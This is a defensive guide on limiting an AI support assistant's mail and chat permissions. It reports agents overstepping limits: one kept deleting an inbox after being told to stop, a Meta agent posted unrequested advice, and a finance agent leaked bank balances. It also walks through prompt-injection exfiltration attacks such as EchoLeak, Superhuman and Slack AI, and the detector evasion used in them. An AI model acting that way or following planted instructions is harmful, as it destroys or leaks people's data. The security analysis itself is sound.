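Suppose the firm connects the assistant in the quickest way and accepts the broadest permissions available. Google's broadest Gmail scope lets a program read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's messages, bypassing the trash. The administrator grants this scope for the 50 staff mailboxes and the support mailbox. In chat, the assistant can read and post in all 80 channels and can edit or delete its own posts.

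For code, the firm uses OAuth, a standard way to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* lists a scope named "repo" that grants full access to public and private repositories. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that these apps cannot have read-only access to source code, so a firm that only wants the assistant to read private code must also let it make changes. Within its scopes, the resulting token allows anything its owner can do, and here the owner is the administrator, who can change all 23 repositories.

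| System | What the assistant can do | Reach | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read messages | 51 mailboxes | Not once an outsider has the text |
| Mail | Permanently delete messages | 51 mailboxes | No, without a separate backup |
| Mail | Send messages | Any address, in any employee's name | No |
| Chat | Read messages | 80 channels | Not once an outsider has the text |
| Chat | Edit or delete its own posts | 80 channels | Only if the service keeps the old text |
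| Chat | Post messages | 80 channels, 8 of them with outside guests | Staff can remove a post, but people may have read it |
| Code | Read code | 20 private and 3 public repositories | Not once an outsider has the private code |
| Code | Change code | 23 repositories | Usually, from the record of earlier versions |
| Code | Publish code or comments | 3 public repositories, open to anyone | No |

Code changes are among the easiest actions to reverse if someone notices them in time, even though they sound the most dangerous. Reading mail changes nothing in the mailbox, but if the agent discloses what it read, nobody can undo that.

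The worst completed effect is the password-reset theft from Willison's example, aimed at the firm's administrator. A stranger gets the firm's web-hosting provider to email the administrator a reset link, then sends the support address a hidden instruction to forward the link and permanently delete the traces. If the model follows the instruction and the provider requires nothing beyond the link, the stranger can take over the hosting account. No one at the firm makes a decision during the attack, and the hosting account is outside the three systems the firm connected.

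Without an attacker, the worst outcome is probably that the assistant permanently deletes mail from all 51 mailboxes. It could do this because it misunderstood a clean-up request or was trying to free space for another task.

The code permissions would be dangerous even without mail or chat. Willison describes a tool server for GitHub that could read public bug reports and private repositories, and create pull requests. An attacker could file a public report with hidden instructions that led an agent to copy private data into a pull request. The broad token gives the firm's assistant the same three abilities.

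### Facts and judgement in the estimate

The firm can check the number of mailboxes, channels and repositories in its settings, and it can test its backups to see whether it could undo a deletion. Ranking the outcomes is a matter of judgement. At this firm, an employee starts each software release by hand, so a malicious code change reaches customers only if that employee releases it. If the employee never reads the changes, this is a weak safeguard, and the firm could reasonably rank a tampered release above the loss of its hosting account.

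Probabilities are even harder to estimate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, which here means the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars in scope. The probability compounds with each step of a task, as it did with each malicious message in the support mailbox.

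A 100-step task has about a 1% chance of at least one harmful action if each step has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, and about a 63% chance if each step has a 1% chance. The firm has no good way to tell which rate is closer to the truth, because harmful actions are rare, so there is little past data, and attackers try to make that data useless. Longer tasks raise the risk. At 0.1% per step, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 slightly less than doubles the chance of harm, from 9.5% to 18.1%, although the paper describes the growth as faster than linear.

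More elaborate scores still depend on judgement. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) measures how far apart two resources are in an organisation's structure and multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. The security team chooses the threshold above which a connection between agents counts as high-impact, and Parisel advises it to record its reasons. The measure doesn't account for what an agent does to a resource, so reading a mailbox and deleting it are zero distance apart. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also relies on scores between 0 and 1 that an organisation assigns to its resources at deployment.

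The estimate also goes out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose owner reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. A new model can also change what an agent does even if its permissions stay the same, as Anthropic found when an upgraded incident-response agent asked another agent to write a fix. The firm should therefore base its estimate on all of the assistant's permissions, including those it has never used, and repeat the estimate whenever it adds a tool or grants a new permission.

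The firm can also use the table to compare limits before choosing one. An assistant that can't send or delete mail could still leak the administrator's reset link by posting it in a shared channel. If it can read only the support mailbox, it can't read the link. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relays a practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. A support assistant rarely needs the administrator's mail to answer a customer, so access to the 50 staff mailboxes is the first thing to remove at this firm.

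## What should the agent be able to read and change in email?

The firm's assistant has no access to the 50 staff mailboxes, but the firm still has to decide what the assistant may do in the support mailbox. Mail services offer a fixed set of permissions, several of which allow more than their names suggest.

### What each mail permission includes

The table lists grants roughly from weakest to strongest, with the narrowest permission that covers each one. The Gmail permission names come from Google's list of scopes. The others come from Microsoft's reference for Graph, the interface programs use to access mail and other data in Microsoft 365.

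| What the agent needs to do | Gmail scope | Graph permission | What else the permission allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| See headers only | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic | Nothing further |
| Read messages | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | Gmail: viewing the mailbox settings |
| Label or flag messages | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite | Gmail: reading, drafting, sending and trashing. Graph: reading, drafting and deleting |
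| Write drafts | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite | Gmail: sending. Graph: reading and deleting |
| Send messages | gmail.send | Mail.Send | Nothing further |
| Delete messages | gmail.modify for the trash, mail.google.com for permanent deletion | Mail.ReadWrite | Gmail: reading, drafting and sending. Graph: reading and drafting |
| Change filters and rules | gmail.settings.basic | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Changing other mailbox settings |

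An agent that counts support requests or finds unanswered ones needs to read only the headers. Headers can still contain secrets, because some services put login codes in the subject line.

Labelling messages in Gmail requires a powerful scope. The gmail.labels scope lets a program edit the list of labels, but to label a message it needs gmail.modify, a variant of gmail.modify reserved for administrators, or the even broader mail.google.com, according to Google's *Method: users.messages.modify*. A firm that only wants its mail sorted therefore normally gives the agent a scope that also lets it email customers. Google's *MCP Reference*, which describes the tools Google offers to agents, lists "TRASH" and "SPAM" among the labels that the labelling tools accept, so an agent could hide a complaint without a tool called "delete".

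Google advises developers to request the full mail.google.com scope only for permanent deletion, but a firm can grant it without meaning to. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older standard protocols for mail programs, requires the full scope. A firm that connects its assistant through an ordinary IMAP tool therefore cannot choose a narrower one.

Graph's Mail.ReadWrite permission currently lets a program rewrite the subject, body or recipients of a message that has already arrived. This is worse than deletion in one respect, because staff are less likely to notice an altered complaint than a missing one. From December 31, 2026, Microsoft will require a separate permission for such changes, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026).

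Control of forwarding belongs last in the table because its effects can outlast the agent's access. If an agent creates a rule that forwards all invoices to an outsider, the mail service keeps applying the rule after the firm revokes the agent's credential. Microsoft's *List rules* shows that inbox rules in Graph fall under the mailbox-settings permissions. Microsoft says these permissions don't include the right to send mail, but a forwarding rule still sends messages outside the firm unless administrators block external forwarding.

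Gmail allows forwarding only to addresses in the organisation's own domains or to addresses that someone has verified. The owner of an outside address is the one who verifies it, so this check doesn't stop attackers from having mail forwarded to their own addresses. A support assistant has no reason to change mailbox settings, so the firm can withhold permission to do so.

### Drafting without sending

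Under the Rule of Two, the best fit for support mail was an assistant that drafts replies for an employee to send. Neither service has a permission limited to drafting replies.

Gmail's compose scope lets a program manage drafts and send mail. Google's *Method: users.drafts.send* confirms that this scope alone is enough to send an existing draft. Microsoft Graph has separate permissions for managing drafts and sending mail, so Microsoft's servers will refuse to send mail for an agent that has only Mail.ReadWrite. That agent can still delete every message in the mailbox.

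So on Gmail, the harness has to enforce the limit. Google's own MCP server for Gmail works this way. *Configure the Gmail MCP server* tells administrators to grant the read-only and compose scopes, and the server offers tools to search, read, label and draft. The credential allows sending mail, but the server gives the agent no tool to do so.

This limit fails if the agent can get the harness's Gmail token. An agent that can run commands on the computer where the token is stored could read it and call Google's send method directly. The harness therefore has to keep the token where the agent's tools cannot reach it.

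A vendor can also add tools to a connector. One Anthropic documentation page describes Claude's Gmail connector as read-only, but TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reports that an update let Claude send and forward messages. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval by default. In Auto mode it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Anthropic's *Gmail* page also lists a tool that creates filters. A firm that chose a connector because it could not send mail would need to review that choice after an update like this.

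*Agentic Email* describes a stricter setup in which someone gives an agent read-only mail access and no internet connection. The agent writes proposed replies to a text file for a person to review. The file is plain text because HTML, the format of web pages and most formatted mail, can hide instructions from the reviewer. The mail service blocks the agent from sending mail, whatever happens in the harness, but someone has to copy each reply into the mail program.

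The invented firm can avoid the copying by splitting the harness. The part that runs the assistant's searches holds a read-only token, and a separate program holds the compose token. That program's only function takes a message's identifier and plain text, and saves the text as a draft reply. The program looks up the recipient itself, so the model cannot choose one, and it contains no code for sending. The compose token could still be used to send mail, but the program is short enough for a developer to read in full.

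### Restricting the agent to one mailbox

The same permission can cover one mailbox or all of them. In Gmail, if someone signs in to the support account and approves the assistant, the resulting token works only for that account. Domain-wide delegation gives broader access by letting a program impersonate users across the organisation. The administrator in the baseline used it to connect all 51 mailboxes, so the firm should revoke that delegation.

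In Microsoft 365, an agent that runs without a signed-in user needs what Microsoft calls application permissions. By default these cover the whole organisation: Mail.Read lets the agent read every mailbox, and Mail.Send lets it send as anyone. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how to narrow them in Exchange Online, the mail service within Microsoft 365. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* works through an example with a single mailbox. For a support assistant, the administrator would take these steps:

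1. Register the assistant as an application in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, without granting it any mail permissions there.
2. Create a service principal in Exchange, which is a record that points to the Entra application by its identifiers.
3. Create a management scope, which is a filter that selects mailboxes, and preview the filter to check that it returns only the support mailbox.
4. Assign the role "Application Mail.Read" to the assistant over that scope.
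5. Run Microsoft's test command against the support mailbox, which should be in scope, and against the chief executive's, which should not.

In step 3, Office 365 for IT Pros filters by the mailbox's display name, so a second mailbox with the same name would also match. Exchange can take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply a change, but the test command skips that delay. An administrator who narrows the assistant's access during an incident could therefore see the new limit in the test while the assistant still has its old access.

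A separate grant in Entra ID makes this procedure ineffective, because Exchange adds permissions together. Suppose a colleague approved Mail.Read for the assistant across the organisation last year while trying out an early version. The Entra grant covers all 51 mailboxes, so the assistant can read all of them even though its Exchange role covers only one. Microsoft gives an example in which one grant covers only mailbox A and another covers every mailbox except A, which together give access to every mailbox.

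The test command in step 5 does not reveal this problem, because it ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. It would report the chief executive's mailbox as out of scope even though the assistant could read it. The administrator needs to check the Entra grants separately, and should also use the assistant's own credential to try to open a mailbox it shouldn't be able to read.

Microsoft launched these controls in December 2022, but Office 365 for IT Pros reports that more than three years later, many scripts still use Mail.Send without restricting which mailboxes they can send from.

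### Limits by label, sender and date

None of the permissions in the table can limit the agent to certain messages in a mailbox, but the harness can do this by adding its own conditions to each search. Google's search tool for agents accepts a query string, so the harness could limit every search to the past 90 days, regardless of the model's query. The harness also has to check the messages returned when the model opens a whole thread, since a thread with a recent reply can contain much older messages.

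A date limit is easy to set up. If 2,500 of the 30,000 support messages arrived in the past 90 days, a 90-day limit keeps the assistant from reading the other 92%, including any old messages with planted instructions. It also keeps the assistant from finding a customer's complaint from last year, so an employee has to look that up.

Limiting the agent to mail from certain senders suits an assistant that serves one employee with a known set of contacts. It is little help for a support address, where most of the useful mail comes from strangers. Even with the limit in place, a stranger's text may still reach the agent if a trusted colleague forwards it.

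Labels can mark exactly which messages the agent should handle, but only a person or a mail rule should apply them, because an agent that can label messages could give itself access to more messages.

The firm could also give the assistant its own mailbox and set up a rule to copy selected support mail into it. The mail service would then enforce the selection, because the assistant's credential would not work on the original mailbox. If the assistant deleted everything it could reach, it would destroy only copies. But the firm has to write the rule well, and staff have to match the assistant's replies to the original conversations. The new mailbox should also refuse mail from outside, or strangers could bypass the rule by writing to it directly.

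### What read-only access prevents

An assistant with only the gmail.readonly scope cannot delete mail, send it in someone else's name, or commit the firm to a refund by email. However, an employee might still repeat a mistaken promise from one of the assistant's drafts.

Limiting what an agent could change would have mattered a lot in February 2026, when one deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent lost the instruction when its context was compacted.

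The agent could access the account through a command-line tool that searched mail and moved it to the trash. The agent wrote a comment about a "nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands until Yue reached the computer. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 messages.

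The agent's task was to suggest deletions, which only requires read access. If the agent had held a read-only token, Google would have refused its first attempt to move a message, whether or not the agent remembered its instructions. The agent's weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox gave little warning of the failure, because the failure depended on the size of the real inbox.

### How mail leaks from an assistant that only reads

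Read-only access is much less effective at preventing disclosure. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Copilot could search a user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack worked without Copilot sending any mail or the victim clicking on anything.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account of an attack on Copilot. The attacker sends an employee one long email containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions are worded as if for the employee and never mention an AI, which was enough to get past Microsoft's injection detectors. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as a guide to leave of absence, so that Copilot will retrieve it for many different questions.

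When the employee asks a question on one of those subjects, Copilot reads the email along with the firm's documents. It follows the instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its working text and writing it into the address of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch any address, including the attacker's.

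Anything in Copilot's working text could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files it had fetched. Microsoft fixed the flaw and confirmed that it had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, also reports no use of it by real attackers. Ravia believes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Only Microsoft could have imposed the necessary limit, either by stopping Copilot from displaying images at addresses the model had written or by keeping outside mail and internal documents in separate sessions. Customers could at most have reduced what leaked by giving Copilot less to read.

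A very similar leak appeared in Superhuman, a mail program with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security firm PromptArmor in January 2026, describes a user who asks for a summary of the past hour's mail. One unopened message contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, copies the other messages into the address of the attacker's Google Form, and presents that address as an image. When the browser tries to load the image, the form records the messages as a submission.

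Superhuman also restricted which sites the browser could contact, but its list of allowed sites included Google Docs, which hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor's researchers extracted the full text of several sensitive messages in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 in another test. They found another route through the assistant's web search, which could open any address. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days after the first report. The same Google Form trick later worked on OpenAI's Codex, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

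Taking away permission to send mail would not have stopped any of these leaks. Superhuman needed to block images from outside addresses and turn off web access while private mail was in the session. Security companies demonstrated these leaks, and neither account of the two mail assistants reports a theft by a real attacker. The demonstrations are still good evidence about permissions, because the vendors accepted the findings and changed their products.

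Even a few password-reset links or one-time codes are dangerous for an assistant to read, and an outsider can often trigger one by entering the firm's email address on a login page. A read-only assistant cannot forward a reset link, but it could repeat the link in chat, or open it if it has a web tool. Codes expire quickly, but this offers little protection because the assistant can act within seconds.

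The firm should therefore check which of its accounts use the support address for login or recovery, and move them to an address that the assistant cannot read. It can also set up a mail rule to divert messages about passwords and codes before the assistant sees them. Moving the accounts is more reliable, because each service words these messages differently and the rule will miss some.

### The case for letting the agent send

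Having employees approve every draft slows replies. A customer who writes on Friday evening with a question that has a standard answer may wait until Monday for someone to send it. If employees send 95 of every 100 drafts unchanged, the review mostly adds delay, and people who approve drafts all day tend to stop reading them closely. A firm that refuses all automatic sending gives up much of what it wanted from the assistant.

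The firm can recover most of the speed without giving the assistant general permission to send email. Suppose it writes five standard replies, such as an acknowledgement and a link to the installation guide. The assistant gets a tool that accepts only a message's identifier and a template number. A separate program holds a token with the gmail.send scope, looks up the customer's address and sends the chosen text. This program sends at most one automatic reply per address per day and 200 in total.

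Each restriction addresses a different harm. Templates prevent false commitments, because an employee has approved every sentence. The fixed recipient stops the assistant from sending one customer's reply to somebody else. The quota limits the damage if the assistant chooses badly all night, and ends any loop in which two automatic systems keep answering each other.

A fixed recipient gives little protection against theft by itself, since whoever wrote the malicious message also gets the reply. Most of the protection comes from the templates. The assistant can answer each message with one of five texts or not reply, so there are six possible outcomes. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so an attacker would need at least eight messages to learn it this way (6^7 is about 280,000 and 6^8 about 1.7 million), and the daily limit means sending them from eight addresses. If the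 templates had a single free-text field, the assistant could reveal the code in one reply.

Free text is easier to justify when the recipient is inside the firm. The assistant could send the support lead a daily plain-text summary through a program that accepts no other address. Neither gmail.send nor Graph's Mail.Send can restrict recipients, wording or the number of messages, so the harness has to enforce those limits.

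### The support assistant's mail permissions

The firm decides to start with drafts. After a month, it can see which drafts employees send unchanged, and those would be good candidates for templates.

| Permission | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | The support mailbox only | Google, because the support account approved the tokens |
| Reading | The past 90 days, without diverted account-security mail | The harness for the date limit, a mail rule for the diversion |
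| Drafting | Plain-text replies to an existing message | The separate draft program |
| Sending | None, since an employee sends each reply | The draft program, which has no function for it |
| Labelling, deleting received mail, changing settings | None | Google, because neither token has a scope for them |

The password-reset theft from the baseline no longer works, because the assistant cannot open the administrator's mail or send email. It also cannot delete customers' messages. A serious flaw in the draft program could still let someone send mail from the support address, though not from an employee's address. Disclosure is the larger remaining danger, because the assistant can read about 2,500 recent customer messages and can still write in chat and code review.

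## What should the agent be able to read and post in chat?

Chat is the easiest place for the support assistant to share customers' emails with the wrong people. Suppose the firm uses Slack, a team chat service. In the quick set-up, the assistant could read and post in all 80 of the firm's channels, eight of which include outside guests.

### Post-only writing

Post-only writing lets an agent add new messages to chat but make no other changes. The agent can't edit or delete messages, invite people, join or create channels, or change settings. Read access is a separate decision, so a post-only agent might be able to read 50 channels or none.

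A new post doesn't change earlier messages. Everyone in the channel can see it, and if it appears under the agent's own name, staff know where it came from. If the agent gives the support team a wrong refund deadline, the message is still there when someone investigates. An agent with editing rights could post installation steps, get a developer's approval and then change the steps. Slack marks the message as edited but doesn't show colleagues the earlier wording.

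A post-only agent also can't edit or delete its own mistaken messages. It has to post a correction, which people who read the first message may miss, or wait for a person to remove the post. Many chat bots report progress by updating a single message, but a post-only agent has to add a message for each step or stay silent until it finishes.

### Webhooks, bots and Slack's scopes

Slack has no scope that allows a bot only to post. The nearest thing is an incoming webhook, a secret web address tied to one channel. The harness sends text to the address, and Slack posts it there. According to Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*, the person who installs the app chooses the channel, and the sender can't override the channel, name or icon. A webhook can't read anything, or edit or delete what it has posted. Anyone who obtains the address can post through it, so the harness has to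 keep the address away from the model.

A bot with its own token is more flexible. Slack requires each message to name a public channel, a private channel or a direct-message conversation. (A public channel is open to the firm's employees, not to the internet.) If the model fills in that destination, it also determines who sees the message. The table shows the scopes a bot needs for common tasks.

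| What the agent needs to do | Slack scope | What else the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Post to one fixed channel | incoming-webhook | Nothing further |
| Post in channels it belongs to | chat:write | Editing and deleting its own posts, sending direct messages |
| Post in public channels it hasn't joined | chat:write.public, with chat:write | Nothing further |
| Post under another name or icon | chat:write.customize, with chat:write | Posing as a colleague |
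| See messages that mention it | app_mentions:read | Nothing further |
| Read public channels it belongs to | channels:history | Reading the whole channel, not just one thread |
| Read private channels it belongs to | groups:history | Reading the whole channel, not just one thread |
| Join public channels | channels:join | Widening its own reading, if it also has channels:history |
| Invite people to public channels | channels:manage | Creating, renaming and archiving channels |

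Slack has separate calls for posting and deleting a message, and it returns an error if the caller isn't allowed to delete that message, but the chat:write scope covers both calls for the bot's own posts. For a bot, the harness therefore has to limit writing to new posts, as it did for drafts in Gmail. A small program holds the token and has a function for posting but none for editing or deleting. Slack can enforce the other limits, because invitations, membership and channel settings need scopes that the firm can leave out.

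A Slack bot's reading scopes determine which kinds of conversation it can read, and its membership determines which specific ones. Employees can usually add a bot to a channel themselves, so it can gain access to more conversations without any change to its scopes. Microsoft Teams can instead limit a permission to one team, chat or meeting, through resource-specific consent. By default, a Teams bot in a channel receives only the messages that mention it. If a team's owner grants ChannelMessage.Read.Group, the bot can read channel messages in that team, but its access to other teams doesn't change. This is much narrower than an organisation-wide grant, but if the team has 20 channels and the agent needs only one, it still gives the agent much more access than it needs.

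### What a single post can do

A single Slack post could disclose dozens of customer complaints, because Slack cuts off messages only after 40,000 characters, or roughly 6,500 words of English.

People may also act on a post that is wrong. In the March 2026 incident at Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, The Information reports. The agent then posted an answer in the forum. The engineer had not told it to do so, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. The employee who had asked the question followed the agent's bad advice, which left data exposed to unauthorised employees. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

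Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a footer identified the author as a bot, that the employee knew this, and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

That may be right about the engineer, but it also means that post-only access would have allowed what the agent did, which was to add one visible, labelled message and change nothing else. Limiting where the agent could post would have been more useful. If the harness had returned the analysis only to the engineer who requested it, the engineer might still have missed the error, but would have had to read the analysis and decide whether to share it before the advice reached the forum.

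Posts also interrupt people. Slack has mentions that alert everyone in a channel, and a bot can copy a thread reply into the main channel, though Slack advises developers to do this sparingly. If an alert reaches all 20,000 employees of a company and each spends 30 seconds reading it, it takes up about 167 hours of work. An agent stuck in a loop can be more disruptive still. Slack generally accepts about one message per second from an app in each channel, so an agent that keeps retrying could post 3,600 messages in one channel in an hour. The harness can remove group mentions from the agent's messages and set a much lower limit on how many it posts.

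Other software may also react to a post. Suppose a workflow phones the on-call developer whenever the word "outage" appears in the incidents channel. At 3 am the assistant posts a summary of a complaint there, repeating the customer's word "outage" for a slow download. The post wakes the developer, even though the assistant has no permission to phone anyone. An agent's post can also start another agent working. In an example thread in SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), a research bot asks for feedback to be incorporated into some advertisements and copies in a writing bot, which produces the first version.

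### Links that send data out

A post in a staff-only channel can send data outside the firm if it contains a link. Chat services often fetch the linked page to show a preview, and the request gives the site's operator the full address, including any text the agent added to it.

For example, an attacker sends the support address a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to end its next summary with a link to a "status page" on the attacker's site, and to add the latest customer's name, email address and complaint to the end of the link. When the assistant posts the summary in the support team's channel, Slack's server requests the page to build a preview, and the customer's details appear in the attacker's server log. This happens without anyone clicking the link, and deleting the post a minute later is too late to prevent it. A web address can easily hold 2,000 characters, enough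 for several short complaints or a password-reset link.

The attack works like the image leaks from Copilot and Superhuman, except that the chat company's server makes the request instead of the reader's browser. Egress control, which is enforced outside the agent and limits the network destinations it can send data to, might not catch the attack, because the harness contacts only Slack, an approved destination, and Slack then contacts the attacker.

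Slack's method for posting messages has settings that turn off link previews for ordinary pages and for media, and the harness can apply both to every message. Someone might still click the link, especially because it comes from the firm's own assistant. A list of approved sites can also fail, as Superhuman's did.

The support assistant doesn't need to write web addresses. When it refers to a complaint, the model can give the message's identifier, and the harness can turn that into a link to the support mailbox. The harness rejects any post in which the model has written an address. Developers will find this annoying when they want a link to documentation, so the firm could later add fixed links to its own manual in the same way.

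### A bank balance in the wrong channel

In October 2026, Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, told Business Insider that his personal finance agent had posted his bank balances in the company's Slack (summarised in Heaton, 2026, *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*). Mac had set up a "CFO" agent on Grok Bot, an agent service from xAI (now SpaceXSI), to send him a monthly report on his own accounts. The agent could read the accounts but not change them. Mac wanted the reports kept private, so he had the agent send them to "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he shared with his agents.

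On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report, which included Mac's balance, savings and largest expenses, in a company channel called "Exec-team". The head of product messaged Mac, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* that the agent had posted under Mac's name, which made the mistake easy to make. In the screenshots Mac published, the agent accepts the blame and offers to delete the post if it is still up.

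The details come from Mac, and no one has published a log of the agent's choices. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and the others could use the same connection. xAI documents this sharing, which made the error possible. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* states that all of a user's bots share one cloud computer, with the same signed-in sessions, files and command-line credentials. Connectors to other services also belong to the whole account. xAI warns users not to put a credential on the computer if another of their bots shouldn't be able to use it.

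Read-only access protected Mac's money but not the information about it. Allowing the agent only to add new posts would not have helped either, because the harm came from a single new post, and the agent would then have been unable to delete it. Only limits on where the agent posts could have stopped the error.

| Limit | Would it have stopped the post? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate connections, with no company Slack for the finance agent | Yes, because Slack would not have accepted a post from it | Someone later connects Slack for another purpose |
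| A list of allowed destinations for the finance agent | Yes, if the list held only the agents' group chat | One list covers all the agents, and another agent needs the company channel |
| A fixed channel identifier for the monthly report | Yes, because the model would have supplied only the text | Whoever sets it up copies the wrong identifier |

Separate connections would have been the strongest of these, because they don't depend on anyone choosing the right channel. The finance agent's job didn't involve the company's Slack. Since xAI's connectors aren't isolated to one bot, Mac would have had to use a second account for his work agents or leave Slack disconnected. After the incident, he disconnected Google, his calendars, banking and payments as well.

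A list of destinations should identify Slack channels by ID rather than by name. "My Personal Exec Team" and "Exec-team" are similar enough to confuse a model, and people can rename channels. A channel's ID stays the same, and a program that compares IDs will not treat two similar names as a match. The person who enters the ID can check it by sending a harmless test message before the first real report.

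The support firm could make the same kind of mistake with a staff channel called "acme-support" and a shared channel called "acme-support-external". The customer might read a summary meant for colleagues and learn that the firm considers the complaint exaggerated. The firm can prevent this by having the harness choose the destination. When someone mentions the assistant, Slack sends the harness the identifiers of the channel and the message. The model writes the reply, and the harness posts it in the same thread. A developer who wants the answer in another channel has to copy it there.

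### Which channels the agent should read

An attack on Slack's own assistant shows why reading needs limits even when the agent can't post. In August 2024, PromptArmor, the security firm that later tested Superhuman, reported a flaw in Slack AI, which answered employees' questions from the messages they had access to. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. The attack went as follows:

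1. An employee stores an API key, a secret that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel.
2. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there for Slack AI.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key.
4. Slack AI searches everything the employee is allowed to see, which includes the private message and every public channel, and puts both texts before its model.
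5. The model follows the attacker's instructions and shows the employee a link that says to click to log in again. The link's address contains the key.

If the employee clicked, the key went to the attacker, who never had access to the private channel. Slack AI didn't cite the attacker's message as a source, so the answer was hard to trace. Slack at first replied that employees are supposed to be able to search public channels they haven't joined, and later released a fix. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

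Slack AI respected the employee's permissions. It went wrong because one search combined a private message with text from a channel the employee had never opened. The support assistant would face a similar danger if it could search all 72 staff-only channels, because employees paste customers' messages into them. The firm can withhold Slack's long-standing search:read scope, which works through an employee's account and covers everything that employee can see, and instead let the assistant read recent messages in a short list of channels.

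The assistant should not be able to read or post in shared channels, because guests there can write instructions that it might follow and can read its replies. If an account manager asks for "similar complaints" in a customer's channel, the assistant could quote another customer. But excluding the assistant would also prevent it from quickly answering the simple questions that guests often ask. A second assistant could answer those if it could read only the shared channel and the public manual. Even if a guest manipulated it, it would have no email or staff conversations to disclose.

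An employee can invite a guest to a channel that used to be staff-only, so before each post the harness should get the channel's member list and cancel the post if anyone on it is from outside the firm. For this check, the bot needs the channels:read and users:read scopes, which let it see the names of channels and people but not messages.

The agent doesn't need to read employees' private messages about pay, illness or complaints about colleagues to answer a support question. With a bot's own token, it can read only the direct messages people send to that bot. If an employee connects the agent through a personal account, however, the same kind of scope lets it read all of that employee's private conversations.

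Even with these limits, everyone in a channel sees what the agent posts there, including people who could not have looked up the information themselves. Salesforce avoids this with Slackbot, Slack's current assistant, which shows users only information they are allowed to access and keeps the exchange private to them. According to Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026), Grok's shared bots use the permissions of whoever is asking when a connection relies on a sign-in, but give everyone the same access when it relies on a stored key. Adding someone to a channel with a bot that uses a stored key can give them access to everything the key can reach. Some products, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, use channel membership as a form of access control.

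The support assistant's mail token gives it the same access no matter who asks. The firm should add the assistant only to channels where every member is allowed to read support mail, or have it reply with the number of messages and their identifiers instead of customers' words.

### What an agent misses if it cannot read the thread

The firm could go further and let the assistant see only the messages that mention it. This needs just the app_mentions:read scope and keeps out almost all pasted customer text. But people in the middle of a conversation rarely write complete questions. A developer might ask, "Is this the same bug as last week?", and the assistant couldn't tell what "this" refers to.

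The assistant may also answer confidently when it lacks important information. Suppose a support employee starts a thread about the export bug. One developer replies that the fix is in the latest release, and another later replies that it fails on Windows. The support employee then writes, "@assistant, can you draft a note telling the customer that the export bug is fixed?" An assistant that can read only this request may write a clear but false note. If it could read the earlier replies, it could point out the reported failure on Windows. Restricting what the assistant can read makes it less likely to disclose information here, but more likely to give a misleading answer.

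When someone mentions the assistant in a thread, a reasonable compromise is for the harness to fetch that thread and nothing else from the channel. Slack's channels:history scope would let the harness fetch the whole channel, so only the harness enforces this limit. An employee may have pasted a malicious message into the thread, so the assistant has to treat the whole thread as untrusted. If the thread is long, the harness could fetch the opening message and the latest 30 replies, and tell the model how many replies it left out.

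The assistant can do some jobs without reading chat. For example, it can take the weekly count of open support requests from the mailbox and post it to chat through a webhook. If employees want to discuss the figures with the assistant, they can do so in a channel where it can read the thread.

### The support assistant's chat permissions

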